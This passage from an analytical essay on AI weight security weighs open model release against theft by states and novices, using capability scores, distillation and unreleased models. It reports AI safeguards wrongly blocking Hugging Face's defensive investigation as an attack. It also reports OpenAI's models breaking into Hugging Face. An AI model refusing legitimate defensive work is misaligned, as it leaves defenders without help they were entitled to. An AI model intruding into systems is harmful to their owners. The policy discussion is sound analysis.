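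The best evidence for the argument about defence came that same month, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to investigate with Claude Opus and Fable, but the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open models instead, including GLM-5.2. Trusted-access programmes like Anthropic's are meant to give defenders what they need without publishing the weights, but a company under attack can't wait for approval.

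The Next Web quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, from the AI safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Defence is easier to share in computing than in biology. Once a company fixes its software, every user can install the fix, but a laboratory with a good open model can't make the public immune to a new virus.

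People can support open models without tolerating theft, because a thief skips the precautions a developer can take before releasing a model. They can therefore consistently support open release of most models and strict security for the most dangerous ones.

### Novices, states and unreleased models

A known weapon does not get harder to make as models improve, so once an open model is good enough to help a novice make one, guarding better models no longer keeps that help from him. Claude Opus 4, the first model under Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, scores 143 on Epoch AI's index. Alibaba's open Qwen3-235B, published two months later, scores 146, and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 152. The margins of error are wide, and the index measures general ability, not biology. But if general ability is a fair guide to how much a model can help with biological weapons, keeping Opus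 4's weights secret now does little to protect the public.

The objection is therefore strong where the argument for weight security depends on the threat from novices. It also applies to some states, since a government that lacks only one scarce specialist does not need to steal weights once an open model can do that specialist's work. Just Security warns that abilities copied through distillation could pass from Chinese companies to China's military and intelligence services, and weight security would not prevent that.

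States that compete for the lead need a model at least as good as their rivals' best, which keeps improving. An open model gives them what the leading company had six months ago, while stolen weights give them what it has today. This difference grows if AI speeds up research. If the leading company starts progressing twice as fast, a model six months behind lacks what used to be a full year of progress. Rivals can also download the open model, so it gives a state no advantage over them.

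The objection is weakest for models that the developer has not released. By definition, no open model matches the best of them yet, and a rival can't distil a model without querying it. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not available to the general public. Outsiders may sometimes gain access anyway, as the contractors with a stolen key did in April, but the developer can cut off that access.

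If open models took six months to match the unreleased ones that found December's cryptographic weaknesses, a state that relied on open models might find the same weaknesses around June 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have moved their own systems to newer methods by then. A state that stole one of the unreleased models now would not have to wait for open models to catch up.
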